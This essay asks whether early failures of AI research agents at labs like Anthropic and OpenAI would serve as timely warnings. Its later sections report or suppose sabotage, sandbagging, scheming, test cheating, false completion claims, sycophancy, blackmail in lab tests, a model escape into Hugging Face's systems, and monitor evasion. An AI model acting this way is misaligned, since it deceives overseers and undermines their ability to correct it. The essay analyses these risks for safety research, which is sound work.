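# Would early automated AI research fail visibly enough to serve as a warning?

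## What automated AI research is, and what would make a failure a usable warning

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI. The work includes writing code, running experiments, choosing which questions to pursue and drawing conclusions from the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Today the leading AI companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), give a good part of it to research agents. A research agent is an AI model that is given a goal, tools and a computer, and works through a research task in many steps with little or no human help.

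When an AI agent helps build the next model, its mistakes can end up in that model. Some people who study AI risk expect early failures to be frequent and obvious, which would warn developers and governments before much depends on the agents' work. Others expect the failures that matter to look like successes, or expect the technology to change before anyone has understood those failures.

### How companies build a model, and who does the work

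Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on many examples. Much AI research aims to make training cheaper or the resulting model better. A researcher starts with an idea, such as that a model would learn more if it saw easy examples before hard ones. Someone then writes the code, runs an experiment (usually on a small model, since large runs are expensive) and analyses the results. The company then decides whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or build it into its next main model.

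*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides this cycle into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and lists more than sixty tasks under them, some as specific as watching a training run for signs of trouble. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it by job instead. Research engineers write and debug code, collect data and keep experiments from crashing. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power.

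Agents took on the engineering first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

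A closer measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which rates how far AI has automated a task from 0 to 5. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 means little or no human involvement. Anthropic published ratings of its own work in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. It collaborated on more than 90% and worked fully autonomously on none. About 30,000 agents were running on the main internal platform at any one time. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective", and Anthropic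 was rating itself, so the upward trend deserves more trust than the exact percentage.

The situation at OpenAI is similar. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents did more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

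Those interventions also serve as informal inspections, because a researcher who interrupts an agent sees it going wrong. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. The company cites this as evidence that the work has improved, and it probably is, but it also means that people see fewer of whatever errors remain.

### Work that a program can score, and work that it cannot

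How easily people can spot a failure depends heavily on the kind of task. A verifiable task is one whose success a program can score. Anthropic, for example, gives every new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The main worry with verifiable tasks is reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting how the task is measured instead of doing what its developers intended.

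Open-ended research has no automatic score, so someone has to judge whether the question, method and conclusion are sound. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a summer 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design an experiment to answer each question, run it and evaluate the results. Human researchers then graded them. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They kept using approaches that had obviously stopped working and made little use of feedback.

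Some projects are borderline cases. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of agents had run what it called an open-ended safety project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured between a floor (how well the weak supervisor does alone) and a ceiling (how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents always had a score to improve. The finding also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, a limitation that the 97% score did not reveal.

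Developers train models intensively on problems with checkable answers, and Salvaggio credits this training for much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Models may therefore become better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks without them, where a bad result can be mistaken for a good one.

### One experiment, three ways to fail

Suppose a company asks an agent to test the idea about easy examples. The agent has to train two small models, one with the new ordering and one with the usual random ordering, give both the same exam, and report which did better.

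A failure is obvious if the run crashes overnight and leaves no result, or if the agent hands in a report with an empty table and an accuracy of 130%. Anyone who checks will see the problem, so the company loses a night of computing but nobody builds on the outcome.

The failure might instead be a silent error, a wrong result that looks right in the finished report. For example, an agent might report that a new method beats the old one by three points, but omit that it tried twenty settings for the new method and only the default for the old one. The entire gain comes from the extra tuning. The evidence is in the artifacts, meaning the code, logs and data files that the agent left behind. If nobody reads them, the company may adopt a method that is no real improvement and base the next ten experiments on it.

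In the worst case, the agent skimps on the old method as a form of sabotage, which means deliberately making work worse or misleading while appearing to cooperate. An agent might also promote a method that does harm later, or make a useful safety technique look useless. The post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could poison the training of future models or sabotage alignment experiments, which test ways of keeping an AI's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions.

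A sabotaged report can contain the same numbers as a careless one. But careless errors can occur anywhere, including where reviewers usually look, while a saboteur can choose the spot and prepare an innocent explanation. Finding carelessness in one experiment is a reason to check comparisons more closely, whereas finding sabotage casts doubt on everything else the same model has produced. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an agent that rewrites the exam to raise its score is cheating, but only for the score, and isn't trying to mislead the company about anything else.

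### From a failure to a warning

Toner and colleagues worry that faster progress would make it harder for people to "notice, understand, and intervene". Spelled out in full, a usable warning needs five things to go right:

1. The failure happens, and happens early enough for the damage to be limited.
2. Someone detects it.
3. The people who could act on it learn of it.
4. They read it correctly.
5. Time remains to respond.

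The untuned comparison could fail to become a usable warning at any step after the first. Perhaps nobody reruns the experiment, or a colleague reruns it, sees the three points vanish, and fixes the code but tells no one outside the team. The whole company might hear of it but blame a sloppy agent, when the agent had skewed the comparison deliberately. Or everyone might understand what happened, but only a year after the method went into a model that now does most of the company's research.

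The third link is already under strain. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The Georgetown workshop found that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

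Better disclosure alone would not repair the fourth link. The workshop's participants held different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to settle the dispute. One observer can see a botched experiment as proof that agents are nowhere near replacing researchers, while another sees the same experiment as an early sign of danger.

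A long chain makes any one failure less likely to become a usable warning, but many failures could still make at least one warning likely. If a failure has already happened and each of the remaining four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier links held, the failure has about a 41% chance of becoming a usable warning (0.8⁴). At 50% per link, the chance is about 6%. Agents will fail many times, though. If each failure has only a 5% chance of becoming a usable warning, and fifty occur independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

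The assumption of independence is weak because thousands of agents may be copies of one model with the same blind spots, and the same reviewers may check them all. If there is no time left to act on one warning, there is none left to act on the other forty-nine. The kind of failure also matters, since fifty crashed experiments provide almost no evidence about whether an agent would sabotage the next one.

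People who expect adequate warning tend to stress the first two links, arguing that weak agents will fail often, and clumsily enough for someone to notice. People who doubt it can accept that agents will fail often. Some object that the important errors will be silent, others that companies will keep quiet or explain the evidence away, and others that the fifth link will fail even if the rest hold. A long list of agents' errors therefore does less to settle the argument than either side might hope.

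### Why speed matters

The fear about the fifth link goes back to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion", and people in the field now call the loop recursive self-improvement. The modern version of the argument emphasizes the number of AI researchers. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, whose views appear in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, notes that a company with an AI as good as a top human researcher could run thousands or millions of copies. Several things limit the pace of progress. Experiments need chips and electricity, some facts about the world come only from observing it, and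 the slow steps in any process cap its overall speed. Davidson regards limited computing power as the strongest objection. The workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. Critics quoted by Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, see mostly the automation of coding. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a better than 60% chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

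The time to respond to a failure can become too short well before AI progress becomes explosive. AP (2026) reported in November, based on METR's assessment, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose a company needs six months to find a flaw, trace its cause and change its practice. At double speed, it would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace in those six months, and it might retire the agents that produced the flaw before the fix was ready.

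Speed also affects whether people notice failures. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because agents write code faster than people can read it. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A retrospective test found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website before they reached users. But if automated review replaces human reading, the company also loses a chance for a person to notice something odd. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects on oversight. Outsiders would be even less able to notice failures, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and faster progress could widen the gap between the systems the public can examine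 and the ones doing the research.

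## The case that failures will be visible and will come in time

People who expect adequate warning think research agents will get good at some parts of research while staying bad at others, and that these weaknesses will cost developers money and slow progress. Failures would then be frequent, someone would have a reason to look for them, and there would be time to act. People can hold this view and still think agents could do harm. The view's best-known defenders are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

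The best-supported part of their case is that AI ability is uneven. Agents improve fastest on verifiable tasks, and their judgment lags behind. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the NeurIPS experiment described earlier, the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, and each run ended with more than half its budget unspent. Such poor judgment leads to unconvincing papers and wasted experiments, which an experienced researcher can recognise.

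The developer pays for failures in automated AI research. An hour on an AI chip costs the same whether the experiment is sound or worthless, and a company that builds a worthless method into its next model will fall behind a rival that caught the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect market forces to play a large part in keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

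Weak judgment also slows the acceleration that would make errors dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues apply Amdahl's law here, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If agents do half of AI research a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old pace, research as a whole goes slightly less than twice as fast. Salvaggio adds that agents copied from one model tend to converge on the same tasks, so a company can add agents without adding new ideas.

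The same formula shows how this limit could weaken. The overall speed-up is about ninefold at a 90% share and about fiftyfold at 99%. Companies might also make a lot of progress on verifiable tasks alone. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this would produce explosive progress, but they leave open whether recursive self-improvement requires open-ended research.

### The weaker version comes first

The idea that there will be warning signs before AI becomes far more capable is older than research agents. In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI argued over "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Some expected a sudden breakthrough inside one small group. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a continuous acceleration spread across many groups. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing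 itself, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would already transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later blog post on the dispute, explains that he measured the acceleration by world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

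Opponents pointed to evolution. Human brains are not so different from those of chimpanzees, yet humans build rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are unlikely to miss a huge and easy gain.

For research agents, the argument implies that there should be bungled attempts to corrupt a research programme before any agent can corrupt one without leaving a trace. Developers' early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which they have promised to treat risk as raised, also work best if models approach them gradually rather than jump past them.

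Recent experience fits the argument in one respect, since Claude collaborated on most of Anthropic's research before leading much of it. But the share it led rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months. The "slow" takeoff Christiano had in mind would also last only a few years, and he warned that people could easily waste that time unless they prepared in advance.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down. In Tom Davidson's model, which the post describes, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A company that needs six months to find and fix a flaw would get six rounds of correction in the first three years and two in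 the fourth. Eight rounds might be plenty for a coding bug but are very few for a problem whose cause is in dispute.

### Learning from failure in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar forecast without assuming that AI research itself will stay slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing methods from building products and from adopting those products. Benefits and harms arise mostly when people use a technology, and use spreads only as fast as organisations change. Factories took nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show clear productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. The process is slower still where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice,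 but over two decades, because developers could not let them learn through endless crashes.

Slow adoption gives people a chance to see a system fail while it controls little. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips when someone tells it to fetch some from a shop as quickly as possible. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also treat deception by an AI as an important engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, and better AI also helps to detect deception.

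People who expect visible, timely failures can point to self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. In both cases the failures were public and hurt the company responsible.

Other cases in the same essay are less comforting. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that was available in testing but missing when a prediction was most useful. Hospital use exposed this silent error because patients developed sepsis whether or not the tool had predicted it. The harms of social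 media had no such clear test. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these harms are hard to attribute to any product decision, that research on them remains contested, and that regulators moved slowly.

Automated AI research may never get this kind of test, since a company can use its agents for years without selling them to anyone. In a conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra fears that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to building better AI, so that its effects reach everyone else late and all at once. Narayanan expects the effects outside these companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them. He also thinks that people can partly choose whether change is gradual, and that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason will be that people did not measure enough of the right things.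 He values small failures because they let society build up something like an immune system.

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding that staff were rapidly deferring to AI in many areas, with AI systems acting as team leads, handling purchasing and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Anthropic's figures provide some of this evidence, since they show deference rising fast, but only in research and development.

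*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that self-improving AI would still face external obstacles that it could not remove by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. They also recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because existing incident databases draw on news reports and so contain only what journalists covered. A reader can accept their account of how societies learn from failure and still conclude that many of the systems needed to learn from failures inside AI companies are missing.

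### When the research is about safety

The case is harder to make for safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what could stop developers from obtaining AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

They might succeed and still not make vastly more capable systems safe, either because no amount of expert-level research is enough or because companies give it too little time, computing power or staff. Carlsmith considers these practical shortages extremely serious and admits he has no clever answer to them.

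Developers might also never get such an AI. Carlsmith thinks that models able to escape human control could probably also do expert-level alignment research, so he focuses on models that have the ability but do not deliver. One reason could be scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best work (sandbagging). A model that isn't scheming could also fall short, because alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from and because fitting a model to a particular job takes tedious engineering.

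Carlsmith writes mostly about another obstacle, that people may be unable to tell good research from bad. Besides reward hacking, an agent might play to its reviewers' biases (sycophancy), or the reviewers might have no idea what to think, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness. Cluelessness is the least bad of the three for warning, because clueless reviewers at least know they have a problem, whereas sycophantic work wins reviewers' approval.

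Carlsmith takes some comfort that these problems also affect capabilities research, which makes AI more able. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks central to that research. A sycophantic agent could help a company write a plan for its next system that repeats the company's misconceptions, and the plan would fail. Difficulty in evaluating research therefore slows AI development as a whole, and it also attracts effort to solve it. Cancer research, product design and business strategy all need judgments that no program can score. Whoever learns to check AI work in those fields stands to earn a great deal, and the methods should also help alignment researchers.

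Carlsmith adds that much alignment research is no harder to check than ordinary science. Researchers can test predictions by experimenting on models, repeat the experiments at computer speed, and look inside the models. Conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether an overall safety argument holds together, is harder to check because people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, who complained that ten years of debate had not settled whether he or Christiano was right, even though both were honest and neither was an alien.

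Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways to check the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Even if the larger project failed, the experiments might produce strong enough evidence of danger to persuade people to slow down.

He qualifies this argument in several ways. Mistakes outside safety work tend to do less harm. If reward hacking ruins a training run, the company can try again, but if it leaves a flaw in a safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use), there may be no second attempt. Help from other fields may also come too late, since companies may automate their own research first and turn to biology only when most of an intelligence explosion is over. And general good judgment might emerge only in much more powerful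 models, after training on tasks with clear scores, when scheming is a greater risk.

Carlsmith thinks the most important limit is that conceptual alignment research may be harder to evaluate than other sciences. Scheming would make the comparison even less useful. An AI could do honest work on capabilities and sabotage only the safety research, and reviewers in physics or biology have seldom had to guard against colleagues who want the whole enterprise to fail. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming. He concluded that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is worryingly plausible.

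### Where a developer's self-interest runs out

The claim that poor judgment shows up in bad papers holds only for obvious failures. It depends on agents writing and analyzing about as badly as they choose experiments. If agents learn to write a convincing paper before they learn to choose a good experiment, their papers will no longer reveal their poor judgment.

Silent errors in capabilities research do hurt developers, which gives them a reason to look for the errors, but they may not know where to look. Suppose a company adopts the training method from the earlier example, which beat the old one only because an agent had tuned it more carefully. The next model turns out weaker than forecast. Someone may trace the shortfall to the unfair comparison, or the team may decide that the method failed at larger scale, as many sound ideas do, and move on.

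The braking effect is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone noticing the failure. A method that does not work will not make the next model better, however many people believe in it. The resulting delay gives people more time but no information about what is wrong.

None of this carries over neatly to safety research. Suppose the agent is asked to test a monitor, a program that watches other agents for signs of deception. The agent uses only easy examples and reports that the monitor catches 99% of them. The company installs the monitor and nothing visibly goes wrong, perhaps because no model has yet attempted anything subtle. No one has a disappointing product to investigate. The false result doesn't slow the company down, and it may speed up the next release.

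Companies have a commercial reason to care about safety when harm is quick, public and easy to trace, as it was for Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list industries, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, in which companies left others to bear the harm from poor safety until regulation made the companies pay for it. A narrower version of Carlsmith's hope still holds. A company that wants trustworthy capabilities research will pay for better ways to check AI work, and its safety researchers can use the same tools. But they will have to search for errors that have not yet harmed the company.

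## The case that failures will be hidden, misread or overtaken

The agent that tested the monitor on easy examples did no visible harm, so nobody looked into its report. People who doubt that early failures will serve as a warning often start from cases like this, but their claims differ, and evidence against one may not refute the others. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects the errors that matter to go undetected. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to see plenty of alarming behaviour without knowing what it means. Simon Lermen, who studies the risks of automated AI research, expects progress to outrun whatever people notice.

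### Work that is wrong and looks right

Wentworth made his argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). AI control is the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is scheming, for instance by monitoring it and limiting what it can do. Wentworth accepts estimates of 2% to 20% for the chance that an early, roughly human-level AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his view, early systems matter mainly because companies hope to use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

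In what he considers the typical path to disaster, a company gives its agents that problem and they produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The staff cannot test the solution without building a superintelligence, and all their experience is with weaker models. They decide that the problem is solved and go ahead, which can happen without any agent lying.

The obvious precautions might not help much. If researchers ask the agent to attack its own proposal, it may give arguments that merely sound good to them, since those are easier to find than a real solution. Evidence that the agent isn't scheming also doesn't show that its answer is correct.

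Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control, replied that preventing early AIs from sabotaging research on a large scale still deserves a substantial share of safety work. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had traced their disagreement to how likely early scheming is and how easy it would be to fix, but had not debated those questions fully.

Another commenter asked why agents that were solving old puzzles in physics or biology would fail at alignment. Wentworth answered that the agents would do both at the same time, because training rewards sycophancy where work is hard to check. If he is right, the agents' real achievements in other fields would make people more inclined to trust their alignment work.

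Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since worked out the argument in more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They set sabotage aside and compare two ways honest agents could fail. The agents and their human colleagues might recognize that they haven't found a way to make the next model safe, or they might mistakenly believe they have, in which case nobody gets a warning.

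Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a stronger one. Training agents to win reviewers' approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name.

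Someone who combines the results of ten sound papers can still be misled. Suppose each paper reports a different test, a harmless model passes all of them, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a schemer has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten (0.5¹⁰). Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a schemer passes every test if the theory is wrong. The schemer's chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher, even though no single paper contains an error that a reviewer could point to.

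Other sciences recover from bad judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may get no second attempt, as Carlsmith also warned.

Bowkis and colleagues admit that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Such errors are common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments that could count against their own argument. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team caught nearly all the errors, including errors of judgment, and kept doing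 so as the agents improved, it would be hard to maintain that bad alignment research will usually be mistaken for good research.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to work on the same problems. They also held up on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for cheating, and none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method.

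So agents can do useful alignment research when their results can be scored. But every problem in the study was already known well enough that someone had built a test for it. The paper lists unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the approach. It also notes that each method trained for only about half an hour on one chip, whereas some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. The study doesn't address the part of Wentworth's argument about problems that nobody can yet score.

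There are two other replies. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski finds Wentworth's path plausible but points out that people who want more capable AI also want less slop, a shared interest like the one Carlsmith hopes to draw on. A reader who reviewed Wentworth's post a year later thought it gave too little weight to another of Carlsmith's hopes, that agents will produce convincing evidence of danger in time. Producing that evidence may well be easier than making superintelligence safe, because one clear demonstration can show that a method fails, while no number of successes quite proves that it is safe.

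### Signs without a theory

An online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), titled *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, tells the story of the Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its owner, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, and in June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing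 everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies, like OceanGate, measure a great deal but have no theory for working out which readings are dangerous or what to do about them.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire's probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon did so. Nobody designs an AI model's internals part by part, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

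When the cause of a failure is unknown, some people can see it as a warning and others as a minor bug. The essayist Gwern makes the general point that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". For example, models in laboratory tests have tried to blackmail their operators or even kill them. A model might do this because it is pursuing a goal of its own, or because it is imitating villainous AIs from the stories it was trained on. If the behaviour later stops, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to recognise a test.

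Repeated alarms could make people slower to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "Lemoine effect", in which the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and they are then slow to take it seriously once the technology has caught up. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as a shrug.

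They aren't confident that a disaster would help either. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker AI and make it easy to draw the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's origin. People tend to use a shock to do what they already wanted to do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to.

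The Titan is a weaker example than it first appears. Lochridge had a good idea of what would go wrong, and two months after his warning a group of outside experts wrote to OceanGate with similar fears. The people who understood the danger could not stop the dives. Stopping a system also takes less understanding than repairing it. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence without anyone first having to explain what had gone wrong inside its neural networks. A developer willing to halt can act on a warning sign it only partly understands, but one determined to continue will want a diagnosis first and may treat the lack of one as permission to carry on.

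Critics doubt that any evidence could change the pessimists' minds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers very little empirical support for its case. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake too. But the claim that developers cannot interpret their own warning signs can be tested. It would look much weaker if a company found the cause of some misbehaviour and used it to correctly predict what the next model would do in a situation nobody had tried. It would also look weaker if a company stopped a profitable project while the evidence was still ambiguous.

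People who expect visible failures can point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described what the models did and which controls they bypassed. This account is closer to an air-crash report than Yudkowsky and Soares would have led readers to expect, though it does not yet provide a theory of what the models' successors will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that people who would not act on a prediction can now respond to something that has happened, and then asks how many similar events nobody heard about. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

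### More than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines arguments about the volume of agents' work, the speed of progress and the kind of research that benefits most.

He begins by calculating how much of AI agents' output people could read. AI models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who did nothing but read during working hours would get through about a hundred million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, which has doubled about every seven months, the share they could read would fall to about one millionth within four years.

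People would therefore depend on other AI systems to summarise the work and flag anything suspicious. Lermen doubts that this would keep them well informed. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk based on the paper, he imagines a monitor that has given five false alarms. At the sixth alarm, the person in charge presses OK. Even a true alarm wouldn't show people how to fix the model. Many monitors also rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Agents told to make AI more efficient might replace this with internal calculations that people cannot read.

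Despite the reading gap, people can find common flaws by reading a random sample of runs. If 1% of runs contain a certain flaw, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the agents have completed ten thousand runs or ten billion. Sampling works much less well for rare flaws, since one that occurs in one run out of 100,000 requires a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance. Sampling also helps only if the reader recognises the flaw, which is the problem Wentworth raises.

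Lermen offers a simple model of how quickly AI could improve. Let *C* be how good AI is at AI research. If *C* improves at a rate proportional to itself, then d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, and *C* grows exponentially, with *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*). This feedback would be new, because human researchers do not get smarter every time they improve a model. In the talk he says that the time to act could shrink to days or weeks.

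The equation doesn't establish that, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time and the model doesn't specify *k*, which determines how long that is. There would be time for many corrections if the doubling time were two years, but for almost none if it were two weeks. For the doubling time to shrink, feedback would have to be stronger than in the equation. Lermen acknowledges that his model assumes AI can overcome bottlenecks such as scarce chips, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks such bottlenecks could prevent an explosion.

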